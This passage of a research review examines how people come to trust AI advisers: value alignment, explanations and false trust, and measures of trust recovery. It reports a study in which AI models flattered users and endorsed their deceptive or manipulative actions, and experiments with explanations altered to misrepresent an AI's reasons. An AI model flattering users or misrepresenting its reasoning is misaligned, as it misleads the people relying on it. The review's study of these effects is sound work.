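The paper has no limitations section, but in the conclusion Smith and colleagues call the study a pilot and note that alignment meant only "did the agent do as I do". They want later studies to add real time pressure and to track trust over repeated use, including after the AI makes an error.

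### The same decision for different reasons

An AI can make the same decision as a person for reasons that person rejects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied decision alignment and reason alignment separately. Its 121 participants, from the US and UK, first completed a 21-item questionnaire that scored them on values such as benevolence (caring for the people close to you) and achievement (personal success).

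Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, the writer's best friend is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the writer is exhausted and behind on a presentation for Monday. Going to the party fits benevolence, and staying home to work fits achievement. A language model wrote four replies to each dilemma, using each value once to argue for each option.

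Three chatbots, which differed only in colour and in what they said, gave three of the four replies. For someone who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the replies were as follows.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you and needs you there |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | Coping with a full schedule builds your reputation |
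| Matches reasons only | Stay at home and work | You can't be a warm friend when you are worn out |
| (Not shown) | Stay at home and work | The presentation will affect your standing at work |

For each dilemma, participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. The adviser that matched only their reasons received 40% of the choices, the one that matched only their decision received 29%, and the one that matched both received 31%. The first adviser's leads over the other two, 10.1 and 8.3 percentage points respectively, were both statistically significant.

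Surprisingly, agreeing with the participant about what to do seems to have made an adviser less popular. Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want an alternative to their own view, as long as the argument for it starts from values they hold.

### Was the "opposite" decision what people wanted?

A simpler explanation is that the adviser with the "opposite" decision may often have recommended what the participant wanted. Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the values questionnaire and didn't ask what the person would do. They acknowledge that the inferred decision can differ from the one the person would make.

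Suppose participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser only for its recommendation, and that in 40% of cases they wanted the option their questionnaire didn't favour. Only one adviser ever recommended that option, so that adviser would receive 40% of the choices. The other two gave identical recommendations and would split the rest at 30% each. The actual figures were 40%, 31% and 29%.

A 40% mismatch is plausible for these dilemmas. In another one, a friend who runs charity events keeps asking a pianist to play for free, although she pays the other performers. The friend's next event clashes with a paid concert. The study treats playing for free as the favoured decision for anyone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement. But many kind people would tell the pianist to charge a fee, and the adviser that matched only their reasons gave that advice.

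Of the participants, 88% put concern for others above personal success, so in the four dilemmas about those values, the study counted the self-sacrificing option as "their" decision for most of them. The preference for the adviser with the opposite decision was also stronger in those four dilemmas, as one would expect if many participants didn't want to make the sacrifice.

Only one adviser recommended staying at home, so anyone who wanted to do that had to choose it, whatever they thought of its reasons. The fourth reply would have helped by giving each option two advisers. The researchers could then have seen whether people preferred the one that shared their values.

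Advisers with matching and differing reasons could be compared only when they recommended the decision that the questionnaire favoured. The adviser with matching reasons led by just 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = .54). Reasons may still matter, because the ones compared may have been too similar. Before the main study, other people rated how different the reasons were in pairs of replies that recommended the same option, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.02, and only 24% of ratings were 4 or 5.

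The same people also said what they would do in each dilemma and completed the values questionnaire. Their answers could show how often the questionnaire predicts a person's decision, but Park and colleagues don't report that comparison. Without it, the 40% could reflect either a preference for second opinions or an inaccurate guess about what people wanted. The second explanation seems more likely, since it predicts all three percentages without any special assumption about how people take advice.

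In the Moment is less exposed to this problem because it calculates alignment from people's decisions in triage scenarios. With a general values questionnaire, researchers have to predict choices about pianists and birthday parties from questions that don't cover either.

### Asking for advice and handing over the task

Park and colleagues then asked participants to use the advisers for new tasks. For each of six tasks, participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. These tasks included replying to a hostile comment, apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job applicants should advance. In five other situations, a friend wanted advice. This time, participants could have an adviser draft the reply, or turn down all three and write it themselves.

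| What the adviser would do | Refused all advisers | Choices among the rest: both / decision only / reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| Give advice on a personal message | 11% | 41 / 30 / 29 |
| Give advice on a decision affecting others | 13% | 34 / 30 / 36 |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 27% | 38 / 32 / 29 |
| Send a personal message | 37% | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| Make a decision affecting others | 40% | 32 / 34 / 34 |

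Overall, refusals rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting one act. This is the study's firmest finding, because both figures come from the same six tasks and the same people. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two questions appeared one above the other on the same screen, which may have encouraged participants to answer the second more cautiously. The figure for drafting is harder to compare because it comes from different situations.

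The earlier preference for the adviser with matching reasons disappeared. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched both decision and reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that people may care more about an adviser's decisions when it will act for them. But roughly half of the shift was the loss of the earlier preference, and the fully matched adviser's final 6-point lead could be due to chance (p = .19).

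Participants also had less information in the second part. In the first, they could read each reply and pick the one they liked, but in the second they couldn't see what any adviser would say and had to rely on a recap of their earlier decisions and their memory of three coloured chatbots. When they chose which adviser to let act, each got almost exactly a third of the choices, as it would if people were guessing.

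This may be why alignment had so little effect here but a clear effect on the military medics' choices. The medics judged triage decisions and then chose someone to make more of them, while Park's participants had to use advice about birthdays and art careers to infer how a chatbot would screen job applicants.

People with stronger values were also more reluctant to accept help. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how much higher they scored one value than its rival. The lowest third refused a draft 16% of the time, and the highest third refused 41% of the time. The highest third had the clearest values for an adviser to match, but matching those values didn't make them willing to use the adviser. They may have wanted to write to their friends themselves.

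People in Park's study may also have refused the adviser because they did not want to give up control. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, includes survey questions about an AI that allocates kidneys. In two of the options, the AI reasons as the respondent would and explains itself clearly, and the only difference is whether the respondent can modify its reasoning. A similar pair of advisers in Park's study would have shown whether people objected to the adviser itself or to giving up control.

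### When the AI starts with a good guess

Older experiments at the University of Michigan suggest that the benefit of alignment depends on what the AI would otherwise have done. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants play a soldier searching a town for gunmen. Before each building, a drone reports the chance of a threat and an AI recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot is safer but takes about 15 seconds. The participant decides, sees what was inside, and moves a slider to show how much they trust the recommendations.

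People differ in how much they value safety over speed, and the AI can learn this from their choices. Adapting to each person improved trust when the AI began without a good estimate of people's values, but brought no clear gain when it began with one. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which also leaves the final decision to the human, reports from simulations that alignment matters for trust mainly when the task is risky.

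The same reasoning applies to the military medics. If the baseline AI had shared most medics' priorities, they would have had little reason to prefer the aligned one. The 85% figure therefore depends on how unusual the baseline's choices were, as well as how much medics value alignment.

These participants also learned after each search whether there had been a threat and how long the search had taken, so they could base their trust on results as well as on shared values. People who read about a triage decision usually have only their own opinion to compare it with.

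### Trust that agreement hasn't earned

If people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, it can gain their trust by agreeing when they are wrong. Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it flatters users or endorses whatever they say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

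They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants talked with an AI about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

These results fit well with the simpler reading of Park's study, in which participants chose the adviser that told them what they already wanted to do, and poorly with the idea that people prefer advisers who disagree with them. The situations differ, though, because someone in a quarrel may want support, while someone reading about a stranger's dilemma has no reason to feel defensive.

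Triage decisions often have no agreed right answer against which to check whether a medic's trust is misplaced. One attribute in the American study is how strongly a medic favours patients from their own unit. A medic who strongly favours them will probably trust an AI that does the same, and this will count as a success on the alignment score, even though a wounded soldier from another unit might object.

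One partial check, based on DARPA's comparison with medical imaging, is whether an algorithm's choices fall within the range of those that trusted professionals make. An AI could match one medic closely and still fall outside that range. A study would need to report both how closely the AI matches the medic and whether it falls within the range, since the medic's trust reflects only the match.

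## What do explanations do to people's ratings?

An explanation can raise people's ratings of an AI without helping them judge whether the AI is right. When participants see a decision and its explanation together and give one rating, researchers can't tell whether they were rating the decision or the explanation. If the assistant that refused the student's extension had given a more persuasive explanation, the lecturer might have rated it higher, even though the decision would have been just as wrong for the lecturer.

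Researchers can separate the two judgements by varying the decision and the explanation independently, as Park and colleagues did with their advisers' replies. Park and colleagues also required that readers who didn't know the intended answers could correctly identify each reply's recommendation and underlying value at least 85% of the time.

Studies also need a control group that sees the same decisions without explanations, to show how people would have rated them anyway. Some of the decisions should be wrong and come with explanations like the rest. An informative explanation widens the gap between how often people accept correct decisions and wrong ones, while a merely persuasive explanation raises both rates by about the same amount.

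This test needs questions with right answers, so most of the experiments below use exam questions, prices or predictions. The triage pilot had a group without explanations, but it can't provide this test because its dilemmas had no agreed answers.

### Exam answers that participants couldn't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They recruited people who had finished high school, so that most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

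The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

The main measure is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

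false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

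Because half the answers were wrong, false trust can be worked out from the two middle columns. For the group that saw only an argument for the answer, it is 58 ÷ (74 + 58), or 43.9%.

Someone who accepted every answer would score 50% on false trust, and the people who saw only the answers did barely better. If the AI were wrong one time in ten, someone who accepted every answer would score 10%. False trust can therefore be compared only between groups whose AI was equally accurate.

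Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but in their own table, false trust was highest in the group without explanations. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge. The better evidence for their concern is that the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points. But it also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points, so it was at least partly informative. Every type of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers.

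These results are tentative. Judging by the percentages, people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 45 of 96 when they saw both sides. That difference of seven could easily be chance, and the main text gives no significance tests.

### Why arguments on both sides may help

For the one-sided version, the researchers told the model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was, so readers got a confident argument even for wrong answers. A two-sided explanation gives readers a possible mistake to look for.

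The argument against an answer should also be weaker when the answer is right. In the paper's sample problem, which the AI had solved correctly, this argument was a list of slips that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, with none identified in the answer itself. The argument against a wrong answer might include the actual mistake, so readers can learn something by comparing the strength of the two sides.

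The results fit this account. When people also saw the argument against an answer, their acceptance of wrong answers fell by 11.1 points and their acceptance of right answers by only 6.3. They accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw no explanation, so the added argument didn't simply make them suspicious.

Readers probably need some knowledge of the subject to weigh the two sides. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, false trust was 35.7% with the two-sided explanation and 51.0% with the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, false trust was slightly higher with the two-sided explanation (45.9%) than with the reasoning trace (43.9%).

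Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations worked. The one-sided argument led people to accept the most wrong answers, yet participants said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. The model that wrote the argument was given only the question and the answer, so the argument couldn't have been based on how DeepSeek R1 reached that answer. A researcher who asked only about helpfulness would have chosen the one-sided argument.

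### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied what happens when someone deliberately makes an AI's wrong answers sound convincing. Each of the 205 participants completed 40 tasks in about 45 minutes. The AI gave a right answer with an honest explanation in 10 tasks and a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation in the other 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

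They named the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper's headline finding that people trusted wrong and right answers almost equally is based on this comparison.

The finding doesn't hold for all the ratings. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all tasks, the gap was about 0.37 points. Analysing only the cases where people relied on the explanation may also leave out some of the errors they caught, because someone who recognises a mistake from their own knowledge will probably report relying on that knowledge.

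The experiment also had no group without explanations, and the answer and the explanation always changed together. Participants often trusted wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations, but the experiment can't show how much of that trust the explanations produced. People might have rated the same answers at about 4.5 without the explanations. This is especially plausible for hard questions, where participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

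### Forty tasks in a row

Repeated exposure to wrong answers made people only a little more cautious. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. In a model that allowed for differences between participants, the decline was 0.005 points per task, or about 0.2 over the session. The next rating was almost the same whether the previous answer had been right or wrong.

Most people's general trust in AI was also the same before and after the session. Around 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to neutral, and about as many moved the other way.

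Fan and colleagues report a much larger effect for streaks. Average trust in the next task was 4.1 after participants detected one wrong answer, nearly 2.0 after they detected ten in a row, and above 5.8 after ten good experiences in a row. They describe this as trust eroding and then recovering.

The streaks probably reflect participants' general rating habits more than changes in their trust. Fan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as detected if the participant rated their trust at 3 or lower. Anyone with ten such ratings in a row probably gives low ratings in general, so the next one is likely to be low too. The good streaks seem to have the same problem. They were presumably streaks of high ratings rather than honest explanations, because ten honest explanations scattered at random among 40 tasks would almost never all appear in a row.

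The gradual decline is better evidence because the analysis compared each person's own ratings over time. But some of the decline could be due to fatigue. A group that saw only right answers would have shown how far ratings fall during a 45-minute session without errors.

### Explanations fitted to the user's own criteria

If people prefer an AI that seems to reason as they do, an explanation could win their agreement by misrepresenting the AI's reasons. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested this in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* with 167 people, who predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want another date.

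Participants first made decisions without the AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to different criteria. In the next 50 trials, participants decided, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and then decided again. The researchers never changed the prediction. They changed only the weights in the explanation, by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's:

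weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × participant's weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that education has a weight of 0.2 for the AI and 0.8 for the participant. The explanation shows the true weight of 0.2 at α = 0, but 0.65 at α = 0.75, so the AI appears to weight education much more heavily than it does. Each participant saw ten trials at each of five strengths, without knowing that anyone had adjusted the explanations.

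In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. For dating, agreement had already risen at 0.25. These results are clearer evidence for the effect of reason alignment than Park's experiment, because the decision stayed the same while the reasons given for it ranged from the AI's own to the participant's. They also show that people can respond to seeing their own reasons in an explanation even when the AI doesn't have those reasons.

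In the reoffending task, the adjusted explanations raised trust and satisfaction but didn't change how often people agreed with the AI. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have expected decisions to change too.

When Yang and colleagues revealed what they had done, 71.8% of participants objected to adjusting explanations in the reoffending task, and 95.2% said users should be told. People were more accepting in the dating task but still broadly expected disclosure.

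The baseline in this experiment was the AI's own explanation, so the results show the effect of changing an explanation's content, not of having one at all.

### Job applicants and unexpected scores

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't. Their 218 participants read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%, and participants then gave their own score. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judged against ratings by six graduate students, and three were 40% too low.

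Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained errors that participants could have caught. One showed an applicant's final grade and English lowering the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people notice the errors. When the scores were right, the charts made little difference. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it is what one would expect of a persuasive explanation.

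The charts had no clear effect on trust ratings, but they made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, with average scores of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. They also changed participants' decisions, whereas explanations in Yang's reoffending task changed only people's ratings. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a 2026 study of staff rotas, offers a possible reason. Participants welcomed explanations but accepted no more of the AI's advice, and eye tracking suggested that they read the explanation instead of checking the rota.

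The job-applicant study also examined why wrong scores lower trust. After each applicant, participants rated how unexpected the algorithm's score was on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers call a mismatch between the score and what people expected an expectation violation. The ratings averaged 3.36 for wrong scores and 2.74 for accurate ones.

Trust was 0.44 points lower for the wrong scores, and expectation violation statistically accounted for practically all of that difference. In their behaviour, participants moved about 12 points further from wrong scores than from accurate ones, but only 5 of those points were linked to expectation violation. Some of the rest is probably because a score that is far too low leaves more room for disagreement.

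This doesn't establish that broken expectations cause distrust. Participants answered both questions after seeing the same score, and someone who distrusts a score may also call it unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues had also preregistered a different model, and made expectation violation the central link only while writing the paper. Expectation violation may largely measure the same thing as decision alignment, since a score seems unexpected when it differs from the one the participant would have given.

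### When explanations improve decisions

Some explanations do lead to better decisions. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and another saw how much each feature of the house mattered to the prediction. The other two got counterfactual explanations, which describe how the house would have to differ for the prediction to change. One of these groups saw a single value, such as a floor area of 118 square metres, and the other saw a range, such as 110 to 130.

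Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who got no explanation. They also chose the AI's estimate over their own more often, which was generally sensible because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. This difference in reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The ranges may have worked by encouraging people to follow a good AI, without helping them recognize when it was wrong. Participants who saw them were no better at predicting the AI's output for a new house. The ranges also didn't differ significantly from the other types of explanation, so their advantage is less certain than Röber and colleagues suggest.

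In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but they also made people more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Decisions improved overall because following this AI more often usually helped. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations could make decisions worse. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), which found that AI assistance improved performance, but that showing explanations with the AI's predictions worked no better than showing the predictions alone.

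There is some direct evidence that people catch errors by reading explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one participant said, "I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Participants also said they used explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). This difference is consistent with people catching errors, but it is small and relies on their own accounts of what influenced them.

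### Telling informative explanations from persuasive ones

An experiment can separate the two if every group sees the same right and wrong answers and only the explanation differs. The experiments with exam questions, job applicants and used cars all compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, on both right and wrong answers. The used-car experiment gives the clearest picture because it reports separately how often people followed good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.

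Recording a first choice makes the effect easier to see. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, see an AI's suggestion, and then decide again. Participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong and they had been right. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

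This study's comparisons between types of explanation are less reliable. Spillner and colleagues tested the text explanation in a later round than the group with no explanation, and they changed the AI in between. The two versions were equally accurate overall but may have been wrong about different students, so some of the apparent effect of the text could come from a difference in the AI's mistakes.

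Researchers also need to know whether participants read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The question was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer. Seeing that an explanation is there may still reassure people who don't read it.

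Decisions about values are harder to study because there may be no wrong answer to explain. With Yang's method, researchers can instead keep the decision the same and give some people the AI's real reasons and others false reasons that suit them. If the people given false reasons rate the AI higher, their ratings are poor evidence that it shares their values.

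## How is trust recovery defined and calculated?

Trust recovery is the rise in trust after a violation. Researchers calculate it in several ways, so two studies that report it may have measured different things. Most calculations use three trust ratings, taken before the violation (T1), just after it (T2) and later (T3). An AI that apologises or explains itself usually does so between T2 and T3.

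### Six measures that can disagree

Suppose two groups rate their trust in an AI on a seven-point scale. Group A's average falls from 6 to 3 and then rises to 5. Group B's falls from 6 to 5 and then rises to 5.5. In both groups, T3 comes four trials after T2.

| Measure | Formula | Group A (6, 3, 5) | Group B (6, 5, 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | T3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Points regained | T3 − T2 | 2 | 0.5 |
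| Remaining deficit | T1 − T3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share regained | (T3 − T2) ÷ (T1 − T2) | 67% | 50% |
| Slope | (T3 − T2) ÷ trials between them | 0.5 per trial | 0.125 per trial |
| Time to return | Trials after T2 until trust is back at T1 | More than 4 | More than 4 |

Group A regained more points and a larger share of what it had lost, and did so faster, but Group B ended with more trust and a smaller deficit. If each group continued at its own pace, Group A would be back at 6 after six trials and Group B after eight, although trust may not recover at a steady pace.

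Measuring recovery by points regained favours groups that lost a lot of trust. Group B could regain only one point before it was back where it started, so Group A's two points don't show that its AI handled the mistake better. The final level matters most to someone deciding whether people will depend on the AI now. The share and the slope are more useful for studying how trust rebounds.

Measuring time to return requires frequent ratings and a rule for what counts as a return. For example, a group that starts at 7.95 and ends at 7.89 has not strictly returned to its starting level, but few people would call the difference meaningful.

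*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which any rise in trust above T2, however small, counts as repair and a return to T1 counts as complete repair. "Repair" here means the rise in trust, not the apology or explanation that might cause it. The study's 512 participants read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.35 at the start (T1), 3.19 after the advice (T2) and 3.88 after the AI responded to its mistake, so participants regained about 32% of the trust they had lost.

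Chen and colleagues use T3 as their "trust repair" score when they compare responses to the mistake. The comparison is fair because they assigned people to the responses at random. But readers could easily mistake a trust repair score of 3.99, which is a level of trust, for a gain in trust.

### Why the share regained is unstable after a small drop

The share regained doesn't depend on the rating scale, which makes it tempting to use when comparing studies. A group that falls from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale and then climbs to 70 has regained 67% of its loss, just like Group A.

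When trust has hardly fallen, a small change in T2 can greatly change the share regained. If trust drops from 6 to 5.8 and then rises to 5.9, the group has regained 50% of the loss. If T2 had been 5.9 instead of 5.8, the share would be 0%, and if it had been 5.7, the share would be 67%. Changing Group A's T2 by the same 0.1 in either direction would move its share only between 66% and 68%.

Any ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is uncertain and close to zero, as Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*. Here the denominator is the drop in trust, T1 − T2. If researchers can't rule out a true drop of zero, they also can't rule out an enormous share. Fieller's method, the standard way to calculate a ratio's margin of error, then gives a range with no upper or lower limit. Methods that always produce a finite range can greatly understate the uncertainty.

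Reporting the share only when the drop is statistically significant doesn't fully solve the problem. Franz warns that if researchers discard the cases with unlimited ranges, the ranges they keep may be less reliable than their stated confidence level suggests.

It is safer to calculate the share of lost trust regained from the group's average ratings, and to report the three averages beside it, than to calculate a share for each person and average those. If one participant loses 3 points and regains 2, while another loses 0.2 and gains 1, their shares are 67% and 500%, which average 283%. Together they lost 3.2 points and regained 3, or 94%. Averaging individual shares also leaves out participants whose trust didn't fall, because they have no share, and so excludes the people who reacted least to the violation.

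### Which earlier rating counts as T1?

In the construction-robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 students rated their trust from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 when they had only read about the robot. It rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered a brick, fell to 57.0 after a failed delivery, and rose again to 65.6 after the apology.

The researchers report that the robot repaired 44% of the lost trust. They took T1 from after the successful delivery:

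(65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 ÷ 19.5 = 44%

If T1 is the rating from before anyone had worked with the robot, the answer changes:

(65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (65.3 − 57.0) = 8.6 ÷ 8.3 = 104%

Both calculations are legitimate. After the apology, people trusted the robot about as much as they had before working with it, but they had lost almost all the trust they gained when it succeeded. A study that reports only "44%" or only "full recovery" omits one of these findings, so it should state which rating it used as T1.

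Recovery can also be expressed as a percentage of the rating before the rise. The rise from 57.0 to 65.6 is 44% of the loss but only a 15% increase in the rating. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* (Wan, 2021) points out that an equal percentage fall and rise don't cancel out. Trust that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% goes from 6 to 3 to 4.5.

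### Asking people whether their trust was restored

Some researchers ask participants about recovery directly instead of calculating it by subtraction. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to have 160 people work with a warehouse robot that makes a mistake and then apologises, either plainly or with a joke. At the end, participants will answer separate questions about trust and "trust recovery". *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?* (2026), an experiment about human healthcare providers, used a question of this kind, asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 how far the provider's behaviour had "facilitated restoring your trust".

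A question like this is quick, doesn't need an earlier rating, and lets people decide what counts as restored. But to answer it, they have to remember how much they trusted the provider before, judge how much they do now, and work out whether the provider's behaviour made the difference. They may not be good at any of these. The question also makes sense only if trust was lost. Someone in Group B whose trust never fell might answer either "not at all" or "extremely" to mean that it never fell.

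The construction-robot study instead asked participants to say yes or no to giving the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure, 90% said yes, and after two, 63% did. Average trust at the end of the two tasks differed much less, at 65.2 and 61.0. People seem to have a level of trust below which they stop giving chances, and many can drop below it even when average trust falls only slightly.

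### A drone that missed the danger

An experiment in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) shows how the measures work on real data. Participants watched first-person videos of a house search in which a small drone flew ahead and gave advice on each of three floors.

On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of danger, and participants rated their trust (T1). On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but participants ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that turned out to be defective. They immediately rated their trust again (T2). The drone then either explained which sensor had failed and apologized, or stayed silent. On the third floor, it advised them again, and they gave their last rating (T3) before learning whether the advice was right.

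Each rating was the average score for eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice", on a six-point scale. Kox and colleagues ran the experiment with 64 civilians and then with 65 military personnel.

| Measure | Civilians | Military personnel |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| T2 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| T3 (final level) | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Points regained | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Remaining deficit | 1.16 | 0.76 |
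| Share regained | 33% | 49% |

The civilians regained about a third of the trust they had lost (0.56 ÷ 1.72). Because the drop was large, small changes in the averages would not change this share much. The military personnel did better on every measure of recovery, but the apology had a statistically significant effect only among the civilians. The three averages can't separate the apology's effect from overall trust recovery because they combine people who heard an apology with people who didn't.

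### What each comparison group adds

To separate them, a study needs people who experience the violation without any repair. Their trust may still recover, for several reasons. The AI may perform well afterwards, the shock may wear off, or people may simply get used to the questions. The rise in a group that does get a repair includes all of this as well:

- Rise with repair = recovery that would have happened anyway + repair effect
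- Rise without repair = recovery that would have happened anyway

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the repair effect:

repair effect = (T3 − T2 with repair) − (T3 − T2 without repair)

Among the civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points with an apology and by 0.34 without one, so the repair effect was 0.46 points. Without the silent drone for comparison, Kox and colleagues might have attributed the full 0.80 to the apology, although over two-fifths of that rise would probably have happened anyway. They suggest that trust rose without an apology because each moment without a new danger reassured people.

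The subtraction isolates the repair's effect only if both groups would have recovered by the same amount without it. Random assignment makes this likely, but the AI must also behave identically in both groups apart from the repair.

People's trust in a real machine can also recover when the machine does nothing to restore it. In two laboratory studies reported in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026), people predicted where a robot arm would move. Eyes or arrows on a screen pointed to the target, but in two trials they pointed to the wrong one. Trust fell after these errors and generally rose again during error-free trials.

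A group that experiences no violation answers another question: where would trust have gone if nothing had gone wrong? Suppose it would have risen from 6 to 6.4 as people gained experience. If a violation leaves trust at 5, the lasting cost is 1.4 points, while the remaining deficit is only 1. The formula is:

lasting cost of the violation = T3 without a violation − T3 with a violation

One group in Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's study saw no errors, but only because the robot showed that group no eyes or arrows. The group's ratings are therefore only a rough guide to what the other groups' ratings would have been if they had seen no errors.

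*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) describes an experiment with all the comparison groups. Its 400 participants, in five groups of 80, checked boxes that a robot had picked in a virtual warehouse. In one group, the robot made no mistakes. In the other four, it picked the wrong box three times and then, depending on the group, stayed silent, apologised, denied the mistake or promised to do better.

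The researchers calculated "trust change" as trust after the violation and repair minus trust before the violation (T3 − T1), which is the remaining deficit with its sign reversed. The difference in this score between the apologetic robot and the silent one is the total benefit of the apology. Because participants didn't rate their trust between the mistake and the apology, the score doesn't show how far trust fell before it began to recover.

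### When the groups differ before the repair

Randomly assigned groups can still differ in trust before an apology. In the civilian drone study, the people who would later hear an apology trusted the drone 0.29 points more at T2 than the comparison group did. By T3, after the apology, the gap had grown to 0.74. Comparing only the final levels would therefore count some of the earlier trust as an effect of the apology.

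The groups' overall averages also imply a gap of about 0.3 points at T1. This gap may be due to chance. But each participant watched two searches, each with a different drone, so people in the apology group had already heard one drone apologise before they rated the second. That could have made them more trusting from the start of the second search.

Comparing changes removes the earlier gap, but it can introduce a smaller error through regression to the mean. An unusually low rating is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the person's normal level. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (2019) gives a formula for this effect. If two sets of ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the starting rating and the later change is −0.5, so people who start low tend to gain more even without an intervention.

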